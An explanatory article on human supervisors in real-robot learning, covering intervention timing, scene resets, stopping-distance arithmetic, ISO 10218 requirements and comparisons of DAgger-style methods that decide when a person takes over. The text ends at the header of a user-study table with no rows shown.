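# Human supervisors in robot learning: when to intervene, how to reset, and how reliable the people are

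## What human supervisors do while a robot learns

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data instead of following movements an engineer programmed in advance. The data may be recordings of people doing the task or the results of the robot's own attempts. Engineers can do much of this training in simulation, but simulators reproduce friction, tight fits and soft materials poorly, so for tasks that involve these, many groups let the robot practise on real hardware.

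A robot fails often while it learns, especially at the start. It can jam a part, drop it out of reach or press its gripper into the table, and it usually cannot put things back itself. A human supervisor therefore stays with it to stop the arm, steer it briefly, restore the scene and tell the software whether the task succeeded. This work is slow. In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2025) name the high cost of gathering physical data as a main reason why robot learning has not yet shown the dependable gains from scale that language models have.

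### A bench for inserting pegs

Putting a peg into a hole is a common first exercise. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a free software package for learning on real robot arms, and the package's instructions (SERL's *real franka*) recommend the peg task as a quick way to find faults in a new installation.

One person runs the example bench described here, which combines details from several set-ups. A jointed arm on a table holds a peg in its gripper, facing a 3D-printed board with a matching hole. Two small cameras on the wrist look down at the peg. The supervisor has a keyboard and a SpaceMouse, a puck on a fixed base that can be pushed, lifted and twisted by hand. The gripper copies the puck's movements. The control software clips any command that would carry the gripper outside a box around the hole, as in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). In a sample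 configuration from Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide*, the box is 8 cm deep, 28 cm wide and 7 cm high, and one command may move the gripper at most 2 cm along each axis. The arm receives ten commands a second and each attempt lasts at most fifty commands, or five seconds, as in the peg experiments in *RLIF* (2023), a study of learning from interventions.

### One attempt, from start to reset

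Before the robot moves, the supervisor checks that the gripper is holding the peg straight, the board is inside the box, and nobody's fingers are near the gripper or the board. The supervisor then presses a key to start the attempt.

The robot is now controlled by its policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into its next action. Early in training, its movements look aimless. The supervisor watches with a hand just off the SpaceMouse. Watching takes effort even when the supervisor never intervenes, because they must constantly decide whether to step in.

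Suppose that after two seconds the peg comes down slightly off centre, catches on the rim and stays stuck while the arm pushes. The supervisor intervenes by taking hold of the SpaceMouse, and the person's commands immediately replace the policy's. In the *RLIF* experiments, touching the device gave the supervisor control and letting go returned it to the policy. Hugging Face has the supervisor press the space bar once to take over and again to return control. The person lifts the peg and brings it over the hole (the correction), then lets go (the hand-back), and the policy continues. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes the same sequence with a gear and a shaft, where the person takes over when the gear sticks and hands back control when they judge that the robot can continue. If the arm had started to bend the peg or swing towards someone's hand, the right intervention would have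 been to stop it.

The attempt ends when the peg is fully inserted, when the five seconds run out, or when the supervisor stops it. The learning software needs the outcome as input, so on this bench the supervisor presses one key for success or another for failure.

The last step is the reset. A script lifts the arm back to a starting position. The person frees the peg if it is stuck, straightens it in the gripper and shifts the board a little so that the policy does not memorize a single position. In experiments on real robots, Teegavarapu and colleagues had the supervisor reset by hand after every attempt, varying the objects and the arm's position within set ranges.

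### Learning from examples and learning from reward

This loop combines two ways of learning. In imitation learning, people first demonstrate the task by teleoperation, using the SpaceMouse or a similar device to move the robot. Training then adjusts the policy until its output matches what the person did in the same situation. SERL's instructions specify 20 demonstrations for the peg task.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. After each command the software issues a reward, a number that scores the result. On the peg bench it is 1 when the peg is in the hole and 0 at all other times. Training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

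Σ γᵗ rₜ

as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the value that Teegavarapu and colleagues used on single-arm tasks, a peg seated after 20 steps is worth 0.82 at the start of the attempt, and a peg seated after 50 steps is worth 0.61. Training therefore favours quick insertions over slow ones.

A reward that arrives only at the end gives little guidance about the movements before it. A second learned function, the critic, therefore estimates how much future reward follows from taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a). Each update moves that estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. Over many attempts, high estimates spread backwards from the seated peg to the peg above the hole and then to the first approach. If the supervisor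 records a success by mistake, it raises the estimates for earlier steps in the same way.

A robot cannot learn unless it sometimes tries actions whose results it does not yet know, which is called exploration. The policy typically outputs a preferred movement with a spread around it, and the robot picks its next movement at random from that spread. Random movements next to a rigid board can damage equipment, so the SERL paper by Luo and colleagues calls for a low-level controller that can carry them out safely. They note that a controller that is too stiff may bend the pins of an electronic part during insertion, while one that is too soft may be slow to get the part into place.

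### Why demonstrations are not enough

Even after twenty good demonstrations, the robot benefits from practice, because a skilled demonstrator rarely goes wrong. In all twenty recordings, the peg descends almost straight over the hole. The trained policy copies this well but not perfectly, and on some attempt it drifts three millimetres to the left. The cameras now show a view that no recording contains, so the next movement is close to a guess and may take the peg further off, to an even less familiar view. A few steps later, the peg is pressing on the board beside the hole.

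Slips do more damage in longer tasks when the policy can't recover from them. Suppose the policy slips with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers. Each slip spoils that step and every later one, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most εT(T + 1)/2. For ε = 0.01 and the peg bench's 50 steps, this bound is about 13 steps. Doubling the length of the attempt makes it almost four times as large. If the policy can recover from any slip within three steps, the bound falls to 3εT, which is 1.5 steps in this example and grows only in proportion to the length.

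DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell proposed in 2011, is a way to teach that recovery. The current policy runs the robot, and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the actions the expert would have taken. The policy is then retrained on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The data therefore cover the situations the policy actually reaches, including its mistakes. Teegavarapu and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that this kind of feedback reduces the growth of compounding error from quadratic to linear. Labelling every moment is awkward on a physical arm, so later variants let the person take over instead and use the correction as the label. In the peg example, the correction records how to get off the rim, which none of the twenty demonstrations showed. Reinforcement learning can use the same corrections, as in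 *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced the HIL-SERL system.

It is harder to tell from vendors' figures how much corrections add in practice. *Turning Failures into Training Data Expert Intervention for VLA Fine-tuning*, a company's post on the Open Robotics forum, reports a success rate of 62 per cent after training on 150 episodes and 93 per cent after adding 100 episodes with expert corrections. But the second policy had two-thirds more data as well as different data, so these figures are not enough to establish the post's broader claim that teaching recovery is far more efficient than recording more successful runs.

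### Four jobs, often one person

The supervisor at the peg bench guards against harm, corrects how the robot does the task, resets the scene and judges success. Each of these jobs requires looking at something different and goes wrong in a different way, though they are easy to treat as one activity because the same person does them all.

| Job | Where the supervisor looks | What the supervisor does | What a lapse can cost |
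|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding against harm | The whole arm, its cables, anyone's hands | Stops the arm | Injury or breakage |
| Correcting the task | The peg's tip and the rim of the hole | Steers with the SpaceMouse | Wasted attempts, or a poor example in the data |
| Resetting the scene | Peg, gripper and board, between attempts | Frees and straightens the peg, moves the board | An attempt that cannot succeed from its start |
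| Judging success | How deep the peg sits at the end | Presses the success or failure key | A false reward, which training spreads to earlier steps |

Supervisors have to divide their visual attention between correcting the robot and guarding against accidents. A person watching the last few millimetres between peg and hole is not looking at the arm's elbow. Supervisors who watch the robot on a computer screen, as in *Robot Learning on the Job*, are also limited to what the camera shows.

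Supervisors also have to do several jobs with the same hands. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), which covers five single-arm tasks, people used one SpaceMouse for both corrections and safety overrides. This saves equipment, but a supervisor who sees a danger while easing a peg off the rim of a hole has to switch from correcting to overriding in mid-movement, on the same device. The other hand operates the keys that mark success and failure.

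During the reset, the supervisor is the person most at risk, because their fingers are inside the box and the box only keeps the gripper from leaving. Hugging Face's guide sets a default reset time of five seconds, but a jammed peg can easily take longer to clear. If the loop restarts on a timer alone, the arm could move while the supervisor's hand is still there. Making the software wait for a keypress adds about a second per attempt and gives the supervisor one more thing to remember, but it seems the better choice for a bench like this.

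The supervisor also has to switch often between watching the robot and resetting the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained each of their single-arm tasks on real hardware for up to 10,000 steps. On the peg bench, 10,000 steps would mean at least 200 attempts and about 17 minutes of motion. If each reset takes ten seconds, 200 resets add another 33 minutes. The supervisor would spend twice as long handling the board as watching the arm, and would have to return to watching 200 times. Supervisors may also have to take control while the robot is moving. In the same group's training runs with a two-armed robot, on packing a bottle into a bag and pouring coffee beans, the person controlled the robot for 11 to 25 per cent of the steps.

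Software can judge whether an attempt succeeded, but this seldom removes the human work altogether. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues typically trained an image classifier on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. The classifier generally scored above 95 per cent on test data, but an attempt of fifty images still gives it many chances to be wrong. The SERL paper, also by Luo and colleagues, adds that a policy trained to maximise reward can reach states that the classifier mistakes for success. If the board never moves, the software can instead compare the gripper's position with a target, as SERL's instructions do for the peg, though that check assumes that the peg has not slipped in the gripper. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka*, another guide to learning peg insertion on a real arm, includes an option for a person to judge the outcome, using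 separate keys for failure, neutral and success.

The robot can also take over some of the resets. A second policy can learn to undo what the first has done, for instance by carrying an object back to the bin it came from. A person still has to step in when the object lands where neither policy can reach it.

### How common the arrangement is

Nobody seems to have published a count of robots that learn under a supervisor, but the practice is familiar enough in research laboratories to have standard tools. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a built-in mode, named after DAgger, that alternates between the policy and a human operator and tags the frames in which the person intervened. RLinf's guide lists the SpaceMouse as an option for intervening during training. These tools make a supervised loop easier to set up, but they don't show how many people run one.

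Companies have been hiring robot operators, mostly to record demonstrations rather than to supervise a policy as it explores. A 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times describes Encord, a San Francisco start-up whose staff steer robot arms through household and industrial tasks. Encord sells the recordings for up to $1,000 an hour. Tutor Intelligence runs a 100-robot facility in Watertown, Massachusetts, with operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. China has more than 40 state-owned data collection sites.

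Encord's operators still do parts of the supervisor's work. One, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, empties the mug back into the pot by hand after each attempt and deletes the record when he spills. An operator in another country could delete the record but not empty the mug, so a remote workforce needs either someone on site or a robot that can reset its own scene. Encord also plans a centre in Hayward, California, from which operators would take control of deployed robots that get into difficulty. Their work would be closer to that of the supervisor at the peg bench, except that they would not be beside the robot.

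## Which dangers a supervisor can stop in time

Anyone setting up a supervised training loop must first decide which dangers to leave to the person and which to hardware and software. The choice depends mostly on whether the person can stop the robot in time. The supervisor has to notice the problem and decide what to do, the command has to reach the motors, and the arm has to stop, all before the harm occurs.

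### The time budget

The sum is easiest to use as a distance. Suppose the arm moves at a steady speed v, the person takes R seconds to notice and decide, the command takes C seconds to reach the motors, and the arm then brakes evenly for B seconds. Its average speed while braking is half of v, so before it stands still it travels

d = v(R + C + B/2).

If the supervisor takes 0.7 s to respond, the command is delayed by 0.1 s and braking takes 0.2 s, an arm moving at speed v travels 0.9v before it stops, assuming constant deceleration. These times are round figures for illustration, not measurements. The arm travels about 22 cm at 0.25 m/s and about 90 cm at 1 m/s. To stop within 10 cm, it can move at no more than about 0.11 m/s.

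Most of that distance comes from the supervisor's reaction time. At 0.25 m/s, the arm moves 17.5 cm while the supervisor reacts, 2.5 cm while the stop command travels and 2.5 cm while the arm brakes. Perfect brakes would save only the last 2.5 cm, but a sensor that triggered the stop instantly would cut the total to 5 cm.

A response of 0.7 s also assumes an alert supervisor whose hand is already on the control. If the supervisor takes half a second to reach a stop button, the robot moves another 12.5 cm at the same speed. For a remote operator, a further 0.3 s of video and connection delay would add 7.5 cm. Drivers taking over from an automated car can need much longer than 0.7 s. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that supervisors of learning robots tend to step in once progress has stalled, rather than at a single bad movement.

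On the peg bench, the gripper can move too fast for the supervisor to stop it in time. A limit of 2 cm per command at ten commands a second allows 0.2 m/s along each axis. At that speed the stopping distance is 18 cm, but the box is only 7 cm high. A gripper moving down at full speed crosses the whole height in 0.35 s, half the time the supervisor needs to react. Stopping within 7 cm would require a speed below 0.08 m/s, or just under 0.8 cm per command. The gripper would then need about 3.6 of the attempt's five seconds to cross the 28 cm width of the box, so practice would be slower. Some tasks, such as tossing an object into a bin, cannot be slowed down without becoming different tasks.

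Experienced operators of ordinary machines can react sooner because they know what comes next. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US workplace-safety regulator, a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. A robot that explores is unpredictable even then. On the peg bench, the policy issues seven more partly random commands in the 0.7 s the supervisor takes to respond to the first.

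### Harm that a last-moment stop cannot avert

Even a supervisor who reacts quickly may be unable to prevent some dangers. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block dangerous moves by programs learning Atari games. They called a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand would prevent it. In Pong, entering a forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen is locally avoidable, because the program can move its paddle up just before reaching the strip. Losing a point often isn't, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiments included only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer needed no skill at the games.

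Robots cause both kinds of harm. An arm drifting towards a camera stand does no damage if it stops before contact. But if the gripper grasps a glass bottle too near the top, the bottle may start to slip as the arm carries it over a laptop, and stopping the arm then won't prevent the fall. The mistake was the grasp, made several seconds and dozens of commands earlier, when it may have looked no worse than many grasps that hold.

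With the numbers above, a supervisor can stop a danger in time only if there is at least 0.8 s between when a watcher could first recognise it and the last moment when a stop command could reach the motors and still help. That time covers the supervisor's response and the command delay. With the bottle, the last useful moment comes before the first clear sign, so a faster or more attentive supervisor would not help.

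Changing the training conditions, for instance by using a plastic bottle and clearing the table, is usually better than having a supervisor stop every grasp that looks doubtful. Stopping them all takes a good understanding of the task, and it would also block many attempts that would have succeeded and helped the robot learn.

Some damage also builds up so gradually that no single event gives a supervisor reason to stop the robot. A gearbox may survive a thousand small knocks and fail on the next. OSHA recommends regular inspection because operating programs do not account for cumulative mechanical failure.

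The table applies these distinctions to the peg bench and similar set-ups, using the same illustrative delays.

| Danger | Warning the supervisor gets | Effect of a human stop | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg scrapes along the board at 2 cm/s towards a cable 5 cm away | 2.5 s | Halts the peg after about 2 cm | Supervisor |
| Arm moves at 0.25 m/s towards a person 50 cm away | 2 s | Halts the arm about 27 cm short | Separation, or speed and force limits, with the supervisor as back-up |
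| Peg drives down 7 cm onto the board at 0.2 m/s | 0.35 s | Comes after the impact | Compliant control and a force limit |
| Arm restarts while a hand is in the box | Practically none | Comes after the contact | A device that prevents motion until the person is clear |
| Bottle slips from a poor grasp | Practically none | Does not stop the fall | Unbreakable objects, clear table |
| Gearbox wears from repeated knocks | None in a single attempt | Does not undo the wear | Force limit and inspection |

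In the second row, the supervisor has enough time in theory but should not be the main protection. A lapse once in a thousand attempts may be acceptable if it scratches a board, but not if it breaks someone's wrist.

### Limits that work without the supervisor

Automatic limits act without waiting for a human to respond. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that allow the learner to choose only among safe actions, replace an unsafe action with a safe one, or move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Clipping a command at the edge of a workspace box is a simple example of the last method.

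A workspace box around the hole keeps the gripper away from the supervisor's chair and the camera stand. It does not prevent a peg from pressing too hard on the board, because that happens inside the box, and a box defined only for the gripper does not limit the arm's elbow. Its reliability depends on what enforces it. If the training program enforces the limit, a crash or a badly measured camera position can remove or shift it. Robot makers also offer limits inside the arm's own safety controller, and a mechanical stop, a solid block that a joint cannot pass, needs no software.

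**Speed limits.** A speed limit gives the supervisor more time and lowers the energy of any collision. OSHA adds that if safety depends on a certain speed, a separate safety function should check that the robot does not exceed it. The peg bench's limit of 2 cm per command restricts only what the policy may request, so it does not provide this check on the arm's actual speed. The limit also applies to each axis separately, so by using the full 2 cm on all three axes, the policy can request a movement of about 3.5 cm, or 0.35 m/s at ten commands a second.

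**Force limits.** Some arms are designed to be too weak or slow to do much harm. Others measure the torque at each joint and slow down or stop when it exceeds a set value. The acceptable force depends on the type of contact. OSHA distinguishes between pushing a body part that is free to move and trapping it against something fixed, and adds that the robot must not touch sensitive areas such as the face and throat. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the relevant standards committees, explains that pressure limits are especially important for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece, so an arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a thin metal pin.

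**Compliant control.** A compliant controller makes the arm behave as if a spring connected its actual position to its commanded position, or target. The force is roughly the stiffness times the gap between the two. Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, the peg catches on the rim, and the target keeps moving down at 5 cm/s. After the 0.8 s that a person's stop command takes to reach the motors, the target is 4 cm ahead and the arm presses with about 40 newtons, the weight of 4 kg. If the controller never lets the target get more than 1 cm ahead, the force stays near 10 newtons however long the supervisor takes. This calculation leaves out the impact, which also depends on speed and the moving mass. Rubber pads and springs in the gripper soften the impact and work even if the controller fails.

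An emergency stop is automatic only after someone presses it, so the full human response time still applies. One advantage over steering the robot out of danger is that the supervisor doesn't have to choose a direction. OSHA describes a common error in which a worker tells a robot to move left and it moves to the worker's right. A supervisor facing the arm could make the same mistake with the SpaceMouse and push the gripper further towards what they wanted to protect.

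If the arm has already trapped someone's hand, stopping it may keep the hand trapped, so supervisors need to know how to free a person from the stopped arm. A sudden stop may also make the gripper drop its load. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 standard adds a separate function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, which should not accidentally release the load. This function is also meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine purposes.

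**Hold-to-run and enabling devices.** With a hold-to-run control, the robot moves only while a person keeps the control pressed. A three-position enabling device is a hand-held switch that permits motion only in its middle position. The switch stops the robot if the person lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person may do either. With these devices, a supervisor who faints, trips or walks away stops the robot without deciding to.

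Enabling switches save the time it takes to reach for a button, but they don't help anyone notice danger sooner. Someone who holds the switch in its middle position while looking at their phone still allows the robot to move. The switch also takes up a hand, and the supervisor at the peg bench has none free. If the supervisor held it in the hand that works the keys, they would have to mark the result after the arm has stopped, which seems a minor inconvenience when attempts last five seconds.

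### What ISO 10218 requires

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding safeguards. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, lists laboratories among industrial environments, so research groups are not exempt merely because they do research. Groups that assemble their own bench should also read Part 2. Nelson Shea (2025), who led earlier work on the standard, points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that its requirements apply to the integration, whoever does it, and that many users who assemble their own equipment do not realise this.

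The standard distinguishes automatic operation from manual operation at reduced or high speed. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a mode selector that people can lock in each position, such as a key switch, or an equivalent such as an access code. For manual work at reduced speed, IBF Solutions says the central requirement of Part 2 is a mandatory safety function that holds the robot to the speed set for that application, which may not exceed 250 mm/s. Emergency stops are also mandatory, as are protective stops, which are triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain or scanner. The standard requires an enabling function only in specified circumstances, but OSHA says that when a person works inside the safeguarded space while the robot has power, the robot should be in manual mode at reduced speed and the person should hold an enabling device.

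A robot that obeys the 250 mm/s limit can still be too fast for a supervisor to stop in time. At that speed, it travels 22 cm before the supervisor in the example can bring it to a stop. If the nearest thing the robot must not hit is 10 cm away, the application needs a limit of about 110 mm/s, which the standard allows the integrator to set. The braking time in this calculation should be measured on the actual arm with its actual load. Part 1 has an annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

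The standard also grades how reliable each safety function must be, on a scale of performance levels from a to e. By default, the speed limit, the enabling function and the protective stop need level d, and the emergency stop needs level c. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, the robot-controls maker KEBA said one way to meet the usual requirement for robots is to keep the probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly one failure in 260 years of continuous running. Nobody can claim this for a training script on an ordinary computer, so a speed limit in the script can support the safety function but not replace it. The 2025 edition usually requires only level b for a new class of very weak robots, but most arms fall outside that class.

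A robot running its own policy does not fit these modes well, because it moves by itself, as in automatic operation, but a person sits close by and often reaches in, as in programming. A group can run it in automatic mode with the supervisor outside the safeguarded space, and prevent motion whenever someone enters to reset the scene. The group can also design the bench as a collaborative application, in which people and robot share the space and force limits or distance sensors protect the people. Buying an arm sold as a "collaborative robot" is not enough. ISO avoids that term and stresses that only an application can be validated as collaborative. A third option is to keep the robot in manual mode at reduced speed with an enabling device, if the arm's controller accepts a policy's commands in that mode.

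### Whether the standard covers a changing policy

Neither the scope nor the table of contents of Part 1 mentions machine learning or artificial intelligence. The scope does not exclude an arm for using a learned policy, so the general requirements appear to apply, but there is no sign of special provisions for a policy that changes during training.

*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) raised this difficulty before the 2025 edition. It examined a draft specification for collaborative robots, and ISO has since moved most of that specification into Part 2. The paper objected that the draft required the hardware, software, surroundings and task to be available in finished form before anyone assessed the risks. A robot that learns on the job has no finished task, and the learning itself exposes people to danger. The paper proposed doing part of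 the assessment while the robot runs, using monitors that check its behaviour against safety requirements and block violations.

OSHA advises employers to review the risk assessment whenever the application changes. Taken literally, this would require a review after every policy update, which is impossible when updates arrive every few seconds. The group can instead assess the limits on speed, force and space, by assuming that the policy may send any command and checking whether the limits would still prevent injury. If they would, the assessment remains valid as the policy changes, as long as the limits, gripper, objects and layout stay the same.

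This also makes the safety settings easy to check. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from the settings, to find out whether anyone has altered them since the last inspection. On a training bench, the checksum should stay the same even as the policy changes from day to day.

The legal position depends on the country and the date. IBF Solutions reports that both parts of ISO 10218 became harmonised standards in the European Union on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its machine meets the safety requirements they cover. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition, requires national standards that conflict with Part 1 to be withdrawn by March 2027. In the United States, ANSI notes that a 2025 national standard based on ISO 10218 has replaced the 2012 version, but OSHA's manual chapter still relies on the 2012 version.

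### Injuries during set-up, testing and maintenance

OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan as indicating that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during assembly, installation, testing, programming and maintenance. An older OSHA directive makes almost the same statement. In *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article from the industry trade association A3, the association's standards director, Patrick Davison, says that accidents usually occur during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting. None of the three sources gives figures. An official figure for the share of injuries in these phases is hard to find, and even a reliable one would need to be compared with the hours people spend in each phase to show how dangerous the work is.

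OSHA's individual cases are more useful for someone designing a training bench. In one, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck the worker. Possible causes included poor visibility and the lack of an enabling device. In another, a colleague accidentally switched on the power while a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the worker's hand. In a third, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it caused the sensor to send its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

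In the second and third examples, the robot started moving from a standstill while someone was within reach, so a supervisor would have had almost no warning. The remedy is to make motion impossible during the work, either by isolating the power or by using a safeguard that prevents a restart. The same applies to every reset on the peg bench.

According to OSHA, the most common human problem is over-familiarity, where people who know a robot well put themselves in dangerous positions while programming or repairing it. OSHA also warns that people skip steps when they are under pressure to resume work quickly. A supervisor who has reached into the box 150 times without incident, and has 50 attempts left before going home, is exposed to both risks.

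## Who decides that a human should step in

Hardware and software limits handle the dangers that are too fast for a person, which leaves the supervisor with slower problems, such as a peg that catches on the rim. On the peg bench, the supervisor decides when to intervene in these, so the bench is human-gated. In a robot-gated system, software estimates whether the policy needs help and calls the supervisor, who can do other work until then.

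Human-gated and robot-gated systems both produce misses, where nobody intervenes although the robot needed it, and false alarms, where the intervention was unnecessary. In a human-gated system, misses usually happen because the person was not looking or reacted too late, while in a robot-gated system they happen because the software's estimate was wrong.

### A person who takes over at will

The best-known human-gated method is HG-DAgger. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, developed it to teach a car to drive, because the original DAgger is awkward for human experts. In one common form of DAgger, the software draws lots at every time step and carries out either the expert's action or the learner's. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time feels a lag and starts to compensate, so the recorded actions no longer show how that person normally drives. HG-DAgger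 gives the person either full control or none:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, the expert takes over and steers it back to a safe one.
4. Record the expert's actions during the takeover only.
5. When the expert judges that the car is safe again, the expert returns control to the policy.
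6. After a round of driving, add the recorded actions to the data, retrain the policy and start the next round.

The experiments began with 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. The car had to weave between stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that these drives were too short to establish a statistical difference.

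HG-DAgger requires the watcher to pay attention through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, recognise a bad situation early, and predict whether the policy will cope once it has control again. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues rule the method out wherever the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. Their test car also carried a separate safety driver, so its safety did not depend only on the person giving corrections. On the peg bench, HG-DAgger would meet the footnote's condition for a stuck peg but not for a full-speed descent onto the board.

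*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent human-gated system in which operators wear a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace, so they can see what the policy is about to do. With five correction episodes per condition, a policy trained from scratch averaged 70.3 per cent success on real manipulation tasks, compared with 44.0 per cent under HG-DAgger. A large pretrained policy averaged 76.9 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent under HG-DAgger. The system also trains on the corrections differently from HG-DAgger, so the preview may account for only part of the gain.

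The preview covers 30 actions at 20 per second, or 1.5 seconds, which is longer than the 0.8 seconds that the supervisor's response and the command delay take in the earlier example. But the policy replans every half-second, so only the first third of each plan is sure to be carried out if nobody intervenes. An operator who responds only to those actions will be too late to stop a fast mistake. An operator who also responds to the later ones will sometimes correct an error that the next plan would have avoided.

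### Triggers based on disagreement and doubt

The first robot-gated variants of DAgger tried to predict when the learner and the expert would disagree. In SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the expert takes over when a second network predicts that

‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² > τ,

where π(s) is the learner's action in situation s, π*(s) is the expert's, and τ is a threshold. The network has to predict this because the software cannot know the expert's action without asking. Zhang and Cho set τ at 0.0025. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, this is a difference of 0.05, and about 22 per cent of the initial training examples exceeded it.

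In a racing simulator, Zhang and Cho tested a policy trained only on demonstrations, using a network that predicted when it would disagree with the expert. The car drove flawlessly when the expert took over at the network's signal, which put the expert in control 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. This expert was a computer program that had exact knowledge of the road and the other cars and could take over instantly. A person needs warning, and in one further run the network was trained to predict disagreement a second ahead, with similar results.

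A single threshold for disagreement treats all situations alike. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out that a small steering error matters next to a wall and hardly matters in open space. A fixed τ is therefore too strict in one place and too lax in the other. Their method trains an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble the training data and to diverge in unfamiliar ones. The learner may act only if

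‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the ensemble's average action, a* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance of the ensemble's actions and χ is a second threshold. If either condition fails, the expert acts.

The spread is a proxy for danger, and it works only if experts avoid dangerous places, so that unfamiliar situations tend to be the risky ones. Peg insertion does not fit this assumption well, because every good demonstration passes within millimetres of the rim, which makes the most delicate part of the task also one of the most familiar.

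The first condition also compares the learner's action with the expert's, so a person would have to keep supplying actions even while the learner was in control. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a successor method, describes EnsembleDAgger as requiring an expert action at every time step. To free the supervisor's attention, a group would have to use the ensemble's spread alone. It could set the threshold χ as HG-DAgger does, by logging the spread each time the expert takes over and averaging the last quarter of the entries. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues found that cars starting in situations below this threshold had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars starting above it.

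### Separate thresholds and a budget of requests

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses separate thresholds to start and end an intervention. With a single threshold, the system can call the supervisor, release them and call again a moment later. In *LazyDAgger*, an intervention starts when the predicted disagreement between the supervisor and the policy reaches β_H, and ends only when the measured disagreement falls below a lower threshold, β_R. The software can measure disagreement during the intervention by comparing the supervisor's commands with those the policy would have given.

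Fewer, longer interventions save time because each one interrupts whatever else the supervisor is doing. LazyDAgger expresses the supervisor's burden as

B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L is the time each switch takes and D is the time the person spends steering. Suppose a switch takes 3 seconds and the robot receives ten commands a second. Ten interventions of two commands each involve 20 switches and cost the supervisor 62 seconds. Two interventions of ten commands each provide the same amount of correction and cost 14 seconds.

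On three simulated movement tasks with a trained program as supervisor, LazyDAgger switched control between robot and supervisor 60 per cent less often on average than SafeDAgger. When a real two-armed robot handled fabric, LazyDAgger again made 60 per cent fewer switches, and its success rate was 60 per cent higher.

The same group's next method deals with the delicate but familiar moments that an ensemble overlooks. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, request help if

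Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, a) > β_h.

Novelty is the spread of predictions across an ensemble. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q is a critic that estimates the discounted probability that the policy will complete the task after taking action a in state s. A state where a ring is wedged against the side of a cylinder may have low novelty but high risk.

The supervisor sets these thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget α, the share of time steps at which they are willing to receive a request. The software then sets each threshold so that a share α of the states visited so far lies above it. With two triggers, requests can total almost twice the budget. At α = 1 per cent in the main experiment, novelty caused switches at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. On the peg bench, the same setting would produce between 100 and 200 requests in 10,000 commands, or roughly one request every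 one or two attempts.

In that experiment, a simulated arm learned to thread a ring over a cylinder. Working alone after training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, against 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either trigger reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. But its supervisor also steered for longer, taking about 44 actions per successful training episode compared with 20 under HG-DAgger. Its advantage probably comes partly from more human data and partly from better-timed requests.

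The accompanying user study measured the burden on people. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Under the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game whenever no robot was requesting help. Under HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play.

| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
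|---|---|---|---|---|---|
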